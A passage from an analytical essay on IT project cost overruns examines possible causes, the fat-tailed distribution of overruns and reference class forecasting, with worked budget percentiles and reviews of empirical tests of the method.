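| Immaturity | IT is a young field with weaker standards and fewer established practices than construction |
| Intangibility | Nobody can see how much of the software is finished, and additions are easy to accept |
| Unclear goals | Vague or shifting aims let the project drift and grow |
| Resistance | New systems change people's work and power, and those affected push back |
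| Bespoke design | Teams build one-off systems instead of using standard units |
| Hasty decisions | Owners commit before they have prepared the project properly |

Several of these apply to nearly every IT project. All software is intangible, for instance, so intangibility may help explain why IT projects differ from bridges, but not why one payroll system finishes on budget and another costs ten times its budget. It could explain that difference only indirectly, perhaps by letting a serious problem go unnoticed for longer. A project whose problems are found early could then finish near its budget, while one whose problems stay hidden until the final tests could not.

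If the field's immaturity were the main cause, overruns should have shrunk as the field matured. They didn't change measurably between 2002 and 2014, though 13 years may be too short to tell.

There is better evidence for unclear goals and hasty decisions as causes, at least in Quebec. The Autorité des marchés publics found that public bodies often defined their needs incompletely and wanted approval early, at the expense of careful preparation. In most of the business cases it examined, only one option had a detailed cost estimate, usually the one the organisation later chose. But it studied only 11 projects. If most successful projects have equally thin business cases, hasty approval can't explain why some projects fail and others succeed.

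Bespoke design overlaps with the idea behind the simulation. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe bespoke design as the opposite of modular design, in which each unit has strong connections inside it and only weak ones to other units. A fault in a modular system should therefore stay in the unit where it started. But in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2012 study, standard software did worse than bespoke software. This may be because a standard package still needs connections to the buyer's other systems, each of which may be made to order. If so, the number of connections would predict overruns better than whether the software is standard or bespoke, but the study doesn't include that number.

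### Most IT projects did not exceed their estimates

If planners were generally optimistic, or routinely lied about costs, the typical project should run over budget. For example, if planners in every organisation expected to spend 100 on work that usually costs 125, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost would be 1.25. But according to the *Author's clarification* to the 2022 study, only 1,870 of the 4,677 IT projects (40 percent) exceeded their estimates.

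Flyvbjerg's group used this test to argue against honest error as the explanation for overruns in transport, but it gives a different result for IT. Percival reports that 41 percent of the 5,360 IT projects in the 2025 comparison went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every one of the Olympic Games. Nuclear planners and Olympic hosts appear to be almost always too optimistic, or to almost always understate the cost, but IT planners as a group do not.

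Honest error doesn't fit the data well either. Suppose the ratio of actual to estimated cost followed a lognormal curve with a median of 1.0, so that IT estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. For the mean to reach 1.8, 26 percent of projects would have to cost more than twice their estimates, but only 10.6 percent did. Most estimates were more accurate than this curve implies and a few were much less accurate, so any explanation has to account for a minority of projects that went badly wrong.

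A defender of the optimism explanation might answer that the budgets contained padding. The official contingency of at most 15 percent could offset only modest optimism. But each organisation negotiated its budgets internally, and a department that expects a cut may add money without calling it contingency. Managers may then spend whatever they have, which would help to explain why so many projects finish close to budget.

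Teams can also cut scope to stay within budget. The experienced managers who answered Sauer, Gemino and Reich's survey delivered 93 percent of the planned scope on average. If the typical project in the 2022 data also delivered 93 percent of its scope and spent exactly its budget, the full system would have cost about 8 percent more. Together with 15 percent padding, cuts of that size could hide optimism of about 24 percent (1.15 × 1.08 ≈ 1.24). They could not hide an error as large as that of the students whose theses took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. Some projects lost far more than 7 percent of their scope, but nobody has measured how much the typical project lost.

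The typical public project kept to its budget but finished late, and the delay is consistent with some hidden optimism. But a team can also lose months waiting for a supplier or another department without spending much.

Federal budget resets might also explain some of the good results. US agencies update their forecasts every year, and if a later figure replaced the original in the data, the project would look closer to budget than it was. But this can't be the main reason, because the median for private projects was even lower, at 0.9.

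The best answer is that planners judge the typical case well but neglect the risk of disaster. Suppose every project has a 90 percent chance of costing 100 and a 10 percent chance of costing 900, and planners always estimate 100. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost is then 1.0 and the mean is 1.8, as in the 2022 data. Complexity could cause the projects that cost 900 in this example, and optimism could still be the reason nobody kept a reserve for them.

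This version of the optimism explanation is much narrower than the original. The planners' estimate of 100 is correct if they were asked for the most likely cost. They are too optimistic only if they would also give too low a figure for a high percentile such as P95. The students' thesis forecasts suggest that people do this, since more than half of the students missed even their worst-case dates. No comparable figures exist for the budgets of large IT projects.

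All of this depends on the median being right. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, most software projects overran on effort, schedule or both. If those projects are more typical than the ones in the 2022 data, general optimism becomes a plausible explanation again. But the typical project in the 2012 data on large public projects also finished on budget, so the result doesn't come only from small projects.

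### Data that would separate the causes

An overall median of 1.0 might hide some organisations that are regularly too optimistic and others that regularly pad their budgets. To check, researchers could start by calculating a separate median for each organisation with more than one project in the existing dataset. These organisations account for 4,084 of the 4,677 projects.

Good managers are hard to identify from their records. Budzier and Flyvbjerg observe that every organisation has some who repeatedly deliver on time and on budget. Luck could explain part of this, so these records don't by themselves show that overruns are avoidable. If each project has a 10.6 percent chance of costing more than twice its estimate, about a third of managers would complete ten projects without such an overrun even if all were equally skilled.

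Complexity and bias should leave different evidence. New projects would allow stronger tests if someone collected the evidence at approval, before the outcome could distort anyone's memory.

| Evidence | Optimism about risk | Deliberate understatement | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's private estimate | Same as the official one | Higher than the official one | Same as the official one |
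| P95 from outsiders with the same documents | Higher than the team's | Higher than the official one | About the same as the team's |
| Where the extra cost appears | No particular pattern | Early, once suppliers price the work | In one component, then in those linked to it |

The 2022 dataset does not record when during a project the overruns occurred. To fill in the last row, an owner would have to map the dependencies between components at approval and record spending on each component every month. If overruns in one component were regularly followed by overruns in the components linked to it, and densely linked systems had more extreme overruns than loosely linked ones of the same size, this would support the spreading-faults explanation much more strongly than the simulation does.

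The P95 estimates could also help settle the dispute over root causes. If far more than 5 percent of projects exceeded their teams' P95s, the teams had underestimated the risk, but Love could still argue that nobody could have known better. An outsider could set a second P95 for each project using only data from past projects. If about 5 percent of projects exceeded the outsider's P95s, the risk was knowable, and Flyvbjerg would have a good case that the planners should have allowed for it.

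Such a study would need roughly 2,300 projects to include 30 that cost more than ten times their estimates, because only about 1.3 percent of IT projects overrun by that much. Few organisations other than national governments run that many projects.

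## How reference class forecasting works on an IT project

A forecaster can use the record of past projects without knowing why they overran, whether from optimism, deceit or a fault that spread. If one IT project in ten has cost more than twice its estimate, the owner of the next one can allow for that risk.

Flyvbjerg divides reference class forecasting into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison. The forecaster then works out how the results of those projects were distributed, such as the share that cost more than 1.5 times their estimates. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and reads off an uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate for a chosen level of certainty. At P80, that uplift would have been enough for 80 percent of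 the projects in the class.

The forecaster doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, because the final costs of past projects already include the effects of late suppliers, messy data and problems nobody would have thought to list. The forecaster treats the new project as an ordinary member of the class unless evidence shows otherwise. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if the managers could show that they estimate significantly better than those who ran the past projects.

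The new estimate must also come from the same stage of planning as the past estimates and treat inflation and contingency in the same way. The largest published set of IT uplifts is in Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study for the UK's Department for Transport by the consultancy that now maintains Flyvbjerg's database. The study removed contingency from the past estimates, so its uplifts apply to an estimate without any reserve. If a budget of 100 million includes a reserve of 10 million, an uplift of 50 percent applies to the remaining 90 million and gives 135 million rather than 150 million.

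### A project estimated at 100 million

Suppose a company is about to approve an IT project with an estimated cost of 100 million dollars, and uses the 4,677 projects in the 2022 dataset as its reference class. Of these, 1,870 cost more than their estimates and 2,807, or 60 percent, finished at or under them, so the company's P60 budget is 100 million dollars, with no uplift. Only 495 projects cost more than twice their estimates. Budgeting twice the estimate, which is 200 million dollars here, would therefore have been enough for the other 4,182, or 89 percent.

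For higher levels of certainty, the company can use the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to those 495 projects. The share of all projects with a ratio of actual to estimated cost above x is

share above x = 0.106 × (x / 2)^(−1.3)

If the company will accept a risk q of exceeding its budget, it sets the share equal to q and solves for x:

x = 2 × (0.106 / q)^(1/1.3)

For P95, q is 0.05, which gives 2 × 2.12^0.769, or about 3.56. For P99, q is 0.01, which gives 2 × 10.6^0.769, or about 12.3.

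The formula doesn't work for P80, because it applies only to ratios above 2.0. Oxford Global Projects puts the P80 uplift at 50 percent, based on 5,303 IT projects.

| Certainty | Source of the figure | Uplift (percent) | Budget (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P60 | Count of projects | 0 | 100 |
| P80 | Oxford Global Projects | 50 | 150 |
| P89 | Count of projects | 100 | 200 |
| P95 | Fitted curve | 256 | 356 |
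| P99 | Fitted curve | 1,130 | 1,230 |

The last two rows are less certain than the others, because the curve's tail index of 1.3 could easily be off by 0.2. With an index of 1.5, P95 would be 330 million and P99 about 970 million. With an index of 1.1, they would be 396 million and 1.7 billion. Anyone with the raw data could do without the curve by sorting the ratios from highest to lowest. P95 would be roughly the 234th ratio and P99 the 47th.

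The projects in this class are also much smaller than the company's. Half had estimates of 0.7 million dollars or less, so a 100 million dollar project is about 140 times the median. The published mean, standard deviation and maximum of the estimates imply that fewer than 3 percent were for 100 million or more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small, medium and large projects, but even the projects in their "large" group were mostly far below 100 million.

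The public IT projects in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2012 study are closer in size to the company's project, with an average actual cost of 130 million dollars. Of these, 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent, so P80 for the company's project would be slightly under 125 million instead of 150 million. But the median overrun among those 18 percent was 130 percent, so about 9 percent of all the projects cost more than 2.3 times their budgets. The 2022 curve gives almost exactly the same share. This suggests that the smaller projects are a reasonable guide to the risk of a large overrun on a big project, at least up to about P91, though the comparison does not test P99.

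### How much certainty to buy

When the tail is this fat, the choice of percentile affects the budget more than most improvements to the estimate. If the team spends months on its plan and raises the estimate from 100 to 110 million, the budget rises by a tenth, whereas moving from P80 to P95 more than doubles it.

Each extra percentage point of certainty also adds more to the budget than the last. The average increase is about 3.4 million per point between P60 and P89, about 28 million between P89 and P95, and nearly 220 million between P95 and P99. Roads need much less contingency for the same certainty. In the British figures from 2004, a road estimated at 100 million needed 115 million for P50 and 145 million for P90, while P90 for the IT project is 209 million on the 2022 curve.

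Even a P90 budget can give a false sense of safety. HM Treasury warns in *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending proposals, that P90 values often miss rare outcomes with extreme costs. If a board approves 209 million for this project, one project in a hundred like it would still cost six times that budget.

The company could use the mean instead of choosing a percentile, and its budget would then be 180 million. That is more than most projects need and far less than the bad ones need. The mean also depends heavily on how the forecaster treats extreme cases. Oxford Global Projects calculates its means only from projects between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so that extreme cases don't produce enormous uplifts. This gives a mean of 42 percent for IT, compared with a full mean of 73 percent in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2026 table, which covers about the same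 number of IT projects. The trimmed mean is more stable, but a ministry that used it to fund many projects would leave out the ones that cause most of its overspending.

Flyvbjerg recommends P50 for investors with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and P80 to P90 for an owner with a single project and no access to extra money. He was writing about transport, where the median and mean overruns are fairly close. For IT, the P50 uplift is zero, so a portfolio budgeted at P50 sets aside nothing for the projects with very large overruns.

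Suppose a ministry has ten projects estimated at 100 million each. Each has a 90 percent chance of costing that much and a 10 percent chance of costing 900 million. The P50 for each project is 100 million, but the chance that all ten stay within 1 billion is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the ministry holds another 1.6 billion centrally, it can cover two overruns, which is enough 93 percent of the time. Ten separate firms with one such project each would need 900 million apiece, or 9 billion in total, to be safe from an overrun.

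So the ministry can give each project a tight budget if it also keeps a shared reserve. HM Treasury tells British officials to do something similar. They estimate a contingency for each project but typically do not give it to the project team, because the government insures itself. Keeping the money back also addresses Flyvbjerg's worry that project teams spend reserves simply because they have them. Pooling works less well on real IT projects than in the example, because their worst case is not limited to 900 million.

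A firm may not survive one bad project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention Kmart, an American retailer, and Auto Windscreens, a British car glass company, which both went bankrupt partly because they could not manage large IT projects. A firm that can't raise 356 million can still use the forecast by starting with the most it can afford and finding the share of projects above that amount. If its limit is 300 million, the share is 0.106 × 1.5^(−1.3), or about 6 percent. The board then has to decide whether the system is worth a one in sixteen chance of a bill the firm can't pay.

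### Which projects belong in the class

A broad class contains many projects that have little in common with the new one. The 2022 dataset, for instance, mixes warehouse systems with payroll software. A narrow class avoids this problem but has fewer cases. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few and says 20 to 30 similar ones can give robust results. *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts*, a 2017 SCL article by the technology lawyer Michael Bywell, cites an older rule of thumb of ten or more.

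A sample of 20 projects may be enough to estimate the median, but there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that a random sample of that size contains no project beyond the true P95. IT forecasters could sensibly use a narrow class for the middle of the distribution and a broad one for the tail. This assumes that different kinds of IT project have similar tails, which the tests on the 2022 data support only weakly.

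A small reference class can give a misleading estimate even of the median overrun. In 2004, the British uplift for rail at P50 was 40 percent, based on 46 projects. By 2020, the class had grown to 355 projects and the uplift had fallen to 19 percent.

Anyone who wants a project approved has a reason to argue for the reference class that makes it look cheap. Oxford Global Projects publishes one set of IT figures for the world and another for the UK.

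| IT class | Projects with cost data | Cost uplift at P80 (percent) | Projects with schedule data | Schedule uplift at P80 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, including UK | 5,303 | 50 | 1,318 | 58 |
| UK only | 171 | 30 | 36 | 140 |

A British promoter could cite the UK class to keep the budget at 130 million instead of 150 million. For a project planned to take three years, the same promoter would prefer the international schedule figure, which gives 4.7 years, to the UK one, which gives 7.2. A reviewer could reasonably insist on the same class for budget and schedule, unless the promoter had a good reason for using different ones.

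Statistical tests can help decide whether to split a reference class, but they sometimes disagree. Oxford Global Projects compared the costs of British roads with those of roads elsewhere. One test found no significant difference (p = 0.08), but three others did (p of 0.001 or below), and the firm recommended a separate British class. It reports no such comparison for IT. Longer transport projects overran more, which suggested splitting the classes by duration, but the effect was no longer significant once the firm accounted for project type.

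The best protection is probably to have someone outside the project choose the class and write down the reasons before anyone sees the resulting budget. The outsider should also report how much the estimate changes with other plausible classes. The choice hardly matters if every reasonable class gives a P80 between 125 and 150 million, but if one gives 125 million and another 300 million, the board should know before it votes.

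In IT, finding data on past projects can be harder than choosing among them. Bywell points out that the industry has no shared database and that even large organisations may struggle to find ten similar projects of their own, so he suggests that companies pool their records anonymously. He also expects planners and bidders who understate costs on purpose to resist the method, since a comparison with past projects might expose them, and he would make it compulsory where appropriate.

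Bywell also raises a legal difficulty. A customer who sues a supplier over a hopelessly low estimate normally has to show that it relied on that estimate. If the customer had made a reference class forecast, the supplier could argue that the customer relied on its own forecast instead.

### Official uplifts for IT

The British government set uplifts for IT projects before it had a reference class for them. In 2003, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gave ranges of uplifts for several types of project, based on a study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. For "equipment and development" projects, which include software and IT systems, the range is 10 to 200 percent for capital costs and 10 to 54 percent for duration.

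Officials start with the upper figure, which is the average past overrun measured from the outline business case, an intermediate stage before final approval. They then reduce it in proportion to how well the project has dealt with the usual causes of overruns, such as a poor business case. For an IT project estimated at 100 million, the upper figure of 200 percent brings the total to 300 million. If the project has dealt with causes that account for 60 percent of the usual overrun, the uplift falls to 80 percent (200 × 0.4) and the total to 180 million. Officials aim to reduce the uplift to the lower figure of 10 percent by the time the contract is awarded.

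This is cruder than reference class forecasting. The Treasury gives an average without a distribution, so an official can't choose a level of certainty. The budget for the same project can range from 110 to 300 million, depending on how much credit the project gets for managing its risks. The guidance requires clear evidence and independent checks before any reduction, which limits wishful thinking.

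The range still applies, but only as a fallback. The 2026 edition of *The Green Book* tells public bodies to base their adjustments on their own past forecasting errors, or on those of similar bodies, and allows the generic figures if they have no such evidence. The Treasury's web page for those figures, *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), listed no update after April 2013 when it was archived in January 2026.

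Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi prepared the first official uplifts based on reference classes for the UK's Department for Transport, published as *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). The document had distributions for roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels, but for IT it repeated Mott MacDonald's range of 10 to 200 percent. The 2020 update added a distribution for IT.

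| Type of project | P50, 2004 | P80, 2004 | P50, 2020 | P80, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15 | 32 | 16 | 47 |
| Rail | 40 | 57 | 19 | 60 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23 | 55 | 20 | 62 |
| IT | Range of 10 to 200 | Range of 10 to 200 | 0 | 50 |

(All figures are percentages added to the estimated cost at the full business case, when the government decides whether to go ahead, except the old IT range.)

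The first recorded use of the 2004 uplifts was on Edinburgh's second tram line, whose business case the engineering firm Arup reviewed for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about 25 percent for contingency and optimism, for a total of roughly £320 million. In October 2004, Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for P50 (255 × 1.40) and £400 million for P80 (255 × 1.57), both above the promoter's total.

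Arup thought its own figures were probably too low too, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and the tram line had not yet reached its outline business case. The rules allowed a smaller uplift if the promoter could show unusually good risk management, but Arup found the case for a reduction weak.

The 2020 update tries to solve the problem of early estimates by giving a separate uplift for each stage. For IT, the P80 uplift is 111 percent at the first business case, 60 percent at the outline business case and 50 percent at the full business case. The P50 uplift is zero at all three. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners stay anchored to their first figures and that only a minority of projects change much in scope.

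However, the uplifts for early IT estimates may not come from IT data. The P80 uplift for IT is 61 percentage points higher at the first business case than at the full one, and the difference is exactly the same for roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings and rolling stock. The firm probably measured this difference once, on transport projects, and added it to the uplift for every class.

The Department for Transport changed its rules in July 2021 to reflect the new research. Planners now have to apply uplifts to the base cost instead of to a mean cost from a risk analysis, according to the department's *Forthcoming change note to active mode appraisal toolkit*. *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* adds that a project needs some uplift from past data even when its planners have identified the risks well. The department has also published the consultancy's curves in a *TAG* workbook, so promoters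 can read off percentiles other than P50 and P80.

Other governments have adopted the method for transport. Bywell, citing Flyvbjerg, lists the Swiss association of road and transport experts as adopting it in 2006 and the Danish transport ministry in 2008. In Britain it has spread beyond transport to housing, where Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues applied it for a public housing agency in *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England*.

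The UK is the clearest case of a government using the method on IT, because its transport ministry commissioned the reference class of 5,303 IT projects. The government's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework 2026*, which helps officials make the case for digital spending, also has an annex on adjusting for optimism, with a worked example. Arup's review used an uplift to set the budget of a tram line, but a published uplift doesn't show that a department has done the same for a particular IT system.

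## Whether reference class forecasting improves forecasts

Nobody seems to have run a fair test of reference class forecasting on IT projects. Such a test would apply the method to a random half of several hundred new projects and compare the forecasts with the final costs years later. In the closest experiment, students planned software that they never had to build. Most tests on real projects concern roads, railways and buildings.

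### Planning software for a robot

In *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013) asked 75 engineering students in Israel to plan software for a robot that builds three towers out of blocks. The customer had mentioned 16 possible features. Two course instructors had independently judged five of them unnecessary, and a separate group of ten students mostly agreed.

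The students first estimated how long each feature would take to develop. Half of them also saw how long a similar feature had taken. The researchers told some students that they were the developers and others that they were consultants to the same project. The students learned only afterwards that the project would last 18 hours, and then chose which features to include.

| Group | Estimate for all 16 features (hours) | Features chosen | Unnecessary features chosen |
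|---|---|---|---|
| Developers without past times | 17.7 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Developers with past times | 25.4 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Consultants without past times | 17.8 | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Consultants with past times | 31.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 |

The past times totaled 43.5 hours. Students who saw them estimated 28.2 hours on average, compared with 17.7 for the others, which closed about 40 percent of the gap between 17.7 and 43.5. Seeing the past times also led students to choose about two fewer features.

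Even the most cautious group, the consultants who had seen the past times, probably chose too many features. At an average of 2.7 hours per feature (43.5/16), they would have needed about 23 hours for their 8.4 features. The developers who hadn't seen the past times would have needed 36 hours, twice the time available.

The consultant role also kept the plans smaller, though it did not make the time estimates significantly more cautious. When they were not given past times, developers and consultants both thought all 16 features would fit into 18 hours, yet the consultants left out five and the developers fewer than three. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that developers overvalue features they feel they own. If so, better data on past projects would correct only part of the problem.

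Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?*, report the same design and similarly conclude that past times and the consultant role reduced these problems without eliminating them. It is safer to count the two publications as one experiment. Its main weakness is that nobody developed the software, so the 43.5 hours might have been wrong for these students.

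### When people had to do the work

*How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) avoided this weakness by having people estimate how long a task would take and then do it. The task, which was unrelated to IT, was to find the two numbers that add up to 100 in each of ten grids. Participants earned money for accurate estimates and for fast work. The instructions didn't mention that the numbers were decimals, so the task looked easier than it was. The analysis covers the 96 people who finished.

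| Group | Estimated minutes | Actual minutes | Average error, early or late (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 10.0 | 18.2 | 12.1 |
| Past average shown before the estimate | 13.3 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Past average shown after a first estimate | 13.6 (first 7.6) | 16.4 | 7.1 |

Knowing the past average of 18.2 minutes reduced both the optimism and the typical error. Buehler and colleagues had reduced only the optimism in their study of students. In a second experiment, Lorko and colleagues instead gave people a fuller description of the task, which removed the bias on average but did not make individual estimates more accurate. People were about equally confident in every group, so a team's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its estimate.

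This reference class was unusually good, and closer than any an IT manager will find, because similar people had done exactly the same task. Even so, participants who saw the average beforehand moved only 40 percent of the way towards it, judging by the group means. According to studies by Jørgensen that Lorko and colleagues cite, software planners usually draw on past projects only if those projects are very similar to the new one. These findings are a reason to have someone else apply the uplift instead of relying on planners to use the data. But the past average would have been about 20 percent too high as a forecast for the second group, which worked faster than the first.

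Software could also choose the past projects. In 2018, El Yamami and others proposed a way to do this when estimating the financial risk of IT projects. Their model uses the k-nearest neighbours algorithm to find the few past projects whose recorded features are closest to the new one's, then uses the spread of their results to adjust a conventional estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues include the paper in their 2025 review but give no error figures for the model, so the review shows how the method could work on IT projects but not how well it works. Like any small reference class, a short list of neighbours would tend to miss rare, extreme overruns.

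### British transport budgets before and after

The most ambitious study of the method in real use, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), covers 107 transport projects that each cost more than 100 million dollars, all approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The 39 British projects based their budgets on reference class forecasting, and the 68 American ones used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through a plan thousands of times with randomly varied costs.

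The British projects overran by 5 percent on average. An earlier study by Mott MacDonald found that 50 large public projects in Britain, carried out before the government adopted reference class forecasting, overran by 38 percent on average. Park concludes that the method has delivered the success its supporters promised.

The fall from 38 to 5 percent exaggerates the effect, because the two groups contain different mixes of projects. The older group covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 newer projects were roads. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' comparison of project types, roads overran by only 15 percent on average. The usual British uplift for roads at P50 was also 15 percent, so adding it to an ordinary set of road estimates would bring the average overrun close to zero even if nothing else changed.

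The baselines may also differ. The Treasury's guidance measures the older study's overruns from the outline business case, whereas Park measures overruns from the approval of construction, after the design was complete. Measuring from this later point usually gives a smaller overrun.

The comparison with the United States is fairer, because the projects date from the same years and are mostly roads in both countries.

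| Projects | Mean overrun (percent) | Median overrun (percent) | Finished within budget (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, budgets at P50 | 5.3 | −4.8 | 62 |
| UK, budgets raised to P70 on paper | −4.7 | −13.8 | Not given |
| US, budgets at P70 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 53 |

Average overruns against the actual budgets were almost the same in the American and British projects, but the British budgets reflected the risk of an overrun more accurately. The target was for about 70 percent of the American projects to stay within budget, but only 53 percent did. The British target was 50 percent, and 62 percent stayed within budget, a difference that could be due to chance with only 39 projects.

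Park also hypothetically raises the British budgets to P70 and finds that the mean overruns then differ significantly (p = 0.032). Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations shows that this p-value comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.064, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For roads alone, the published p-value of 0.085 is two-sided.

Flyvbjerg expected the method to help little where political pressure causes the errors. Kahneman told Park that it should also work against deliberate understatement, as long as an independent body checked the forecasts. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman, but the study didn't measure anyone's motives. It also provides no evidence that the method prevents extreme overruns, since one British project still went 176 percent over budget.

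### Tests on finished projects

Most other researchers have tested the method by working out what it would have forecast for projects that had already finished. Park objects that such tests leave out the pressures on people who forecast a project before its approval. The tests are still useful for comparing techniques, because researchers can check each technique's forecast against the same final cost.

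Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers from 2001 to 2025 on reference class forecasting and found generally positive results, but many of the favourable studies cover only a few projects or a single industry. A 2017 review that they cite found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method outside engineering.

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from the work done and the money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the comparison used one construction project and four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to office finishing. The method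 performed best only when the past projects were similar enough to the one being forecast.

One criterion was stability, meaning how little a forecast changes during the project. Reference class forecasting has an unfair advantage on this criterion, because its users make one forecast before the project starts and don't revise it. Stability is also not always desirable, since an IT manager who discovers a serious fault halfway through should want the forecast to change.

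In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied how similar the projects in a reference class should be. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make projects comparable, and tested the six best on 52 real projects from various industries. With one property, the method improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points and cost forecasts by 1.1. With five, the gains were 6.9 and 3.8 points, but adding the sixth reduced both slightly. Each added property also leaves fewer projects in the class.

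When Servranckx and colleagues also let the spread of past errors affect the uplift, the forecasts were less accurate than the original estimates, by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suspect that this made the forecasts too pessimistic. A P80 budget may be sensible, but it is also too pessimistic to be the most accurate forecast, because it is meant to be higher than most projects need.

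The most accurate forecasting method also depends on the stage of planning. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasting was most accurate before the design was ready, but simple regression and a related statistical technique were more accurate afterwards. This suggests that reference class forecasting is most useful to an IT owner when the team knows least about the system.

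The best forecasting method can also depend on the level of certainty required. Lordan-Perret and others applied a version of reference class forecasting to the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants. Traditional estimates sometimes did better at moderate levels of certainty, while reference class forecasting tended to do better at high ones. That would suit IT, where the danger is rare, extreme overruns, but nine plants are very few for a conclusion about rare events. The same researchers used Wilks' formula to judge how far to trust a threshold. Under that formula, a reference class needs 59 projects for a 95 percent chance that its worst overrun exceeds the true P95, and 299 for the same chance at P99.

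### Iceland, the World Bank and Denmark

Reference class forecasting can't improve much on estimates that are already good. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and found no urgent need for the road administration to adopt the method, because its existing approach worked well enough. Estimates for the typical IT project are also good, so any large improvement in IT would have to come from better forecasts for the minority of projects with extreme overruns.

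More seriously, a large uplift can stop projects worth building. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan asked what would have happened if the World Bank had used the method on 57 hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. It would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, it would not have improved the dams' economic performance.

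This could easily happen in IT. The P95 budget in the previous section was 3.56 times the estimate, so a board that required benefits to exceed it would reject a system expected to return three times its estimated cost. The mean cost, about 1.8 times the estimate, is a better guide to whether a project is worth doing, while high percentiles are for deciding how much money to have available.

The best-known failure of reference class forecasting is the programme to replace all the signalling systems of Rail Net Denmark, which runs the country's railway infrastructure. Rail Net Denmark used the method to set the budget, and the Danish parliament gave it 23.6 billion kroner in January 2009. Themsen followed the programme for *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) and found that it still missed its objectives. Themsen argues that many people who each want a particular result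 always shape an estimate, so a statistical correction can't free it from bias.

An uplift is not neutral, because somebody has to choose the reference class and defend the result. But a single project can't show that the method is inaccurate. Even if every budget were set correctly at P80, one in five would still be too small. Kahneman applied the same caution to a single success, writing in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in his story of the curriculum team was "surely a fluke" and no evidence for the approach.

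### Combined and weighted versions

Reference class forecasting normally ignores what the team knows about its own project, and several researchers have tried to add some of this knowledge. Bordley used Bayesian statistics to revise the reference class forecast with evidence from a detailed model of the project. In simulated decisions, the combined forecast had smaller errors than either the reference class forecast or the model's forecast alone.

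The simplest form of this gives each forecast a weight of one divided by its variance. Suppose the reference class points to a cost of 150 with a standard deviation of 50, and the team's model to 110 with a standard deviation of 25. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8:

combined forecast = (0.2 × 150) + (0.8 × 110) = 118

If the team were overconfident and gave a standard deviation of 10, its forecast would get 96 percent of the weight and the combined figure would fall to about 112. This method therefore gives a team's forecast more weight when the team is overconfident, which is the bias the outside view is meant to correct. It also assumes that both forecasts have a finite variance, but the power law fitted to IT costs has no finite variance.

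Other versions keep the reference class but give the most similar projects more weight. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed one in 2012 that made better forecasts than regression in their experiments. They also studied private equity investments, and Collins reports in *The outside view* that they found the outside view worked better than relying on a few familiar analogies. Zani, Adey and Carroll base the weights on data from past projects instead of expert judgement. Their method made more accurate forecasts than the standard one in a simulated application, but other researchers have hardly tested it.

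Batselier and Vanhoucke later combined reference class forecasting with information from the project as it progresses. *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (2017) describes their method, which gives recent progress more weight than older progress, so the forecast changes during the project. In oil and gas, Natarajan found that machine learning models trained on reference class data clearly outperformed the reference class alone.

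Cantarelli and colleagues think forecasting should probably move towards an enhanced version of this kind, but say that the evidence so far comes from few projects or narrow settings. They also doubt that models that need data collected during a project will suit IT, where such data are harder to collect and interpret. Many organisations don't keep their original estimates, so most IT departments would do better to start with the plain method.

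### Bigger budgets and actual costs

All these tests measure how close a forecast comes to the final cost. Raising the forecast can close the gap without saving any money. If a system costs 130 and its budget was 100, the overrun is 30 percent. A 30 percent uplift would raise the budget to 130 and remove the overrun, but the owner would still pay 130.

The owner may even pay more. Suppose the system would have cost 100, but the team gets a budget of 130 and spends the other 30 on extra features. The project finishes on budget, so it would count as a success for the method in any study that measures overruns.

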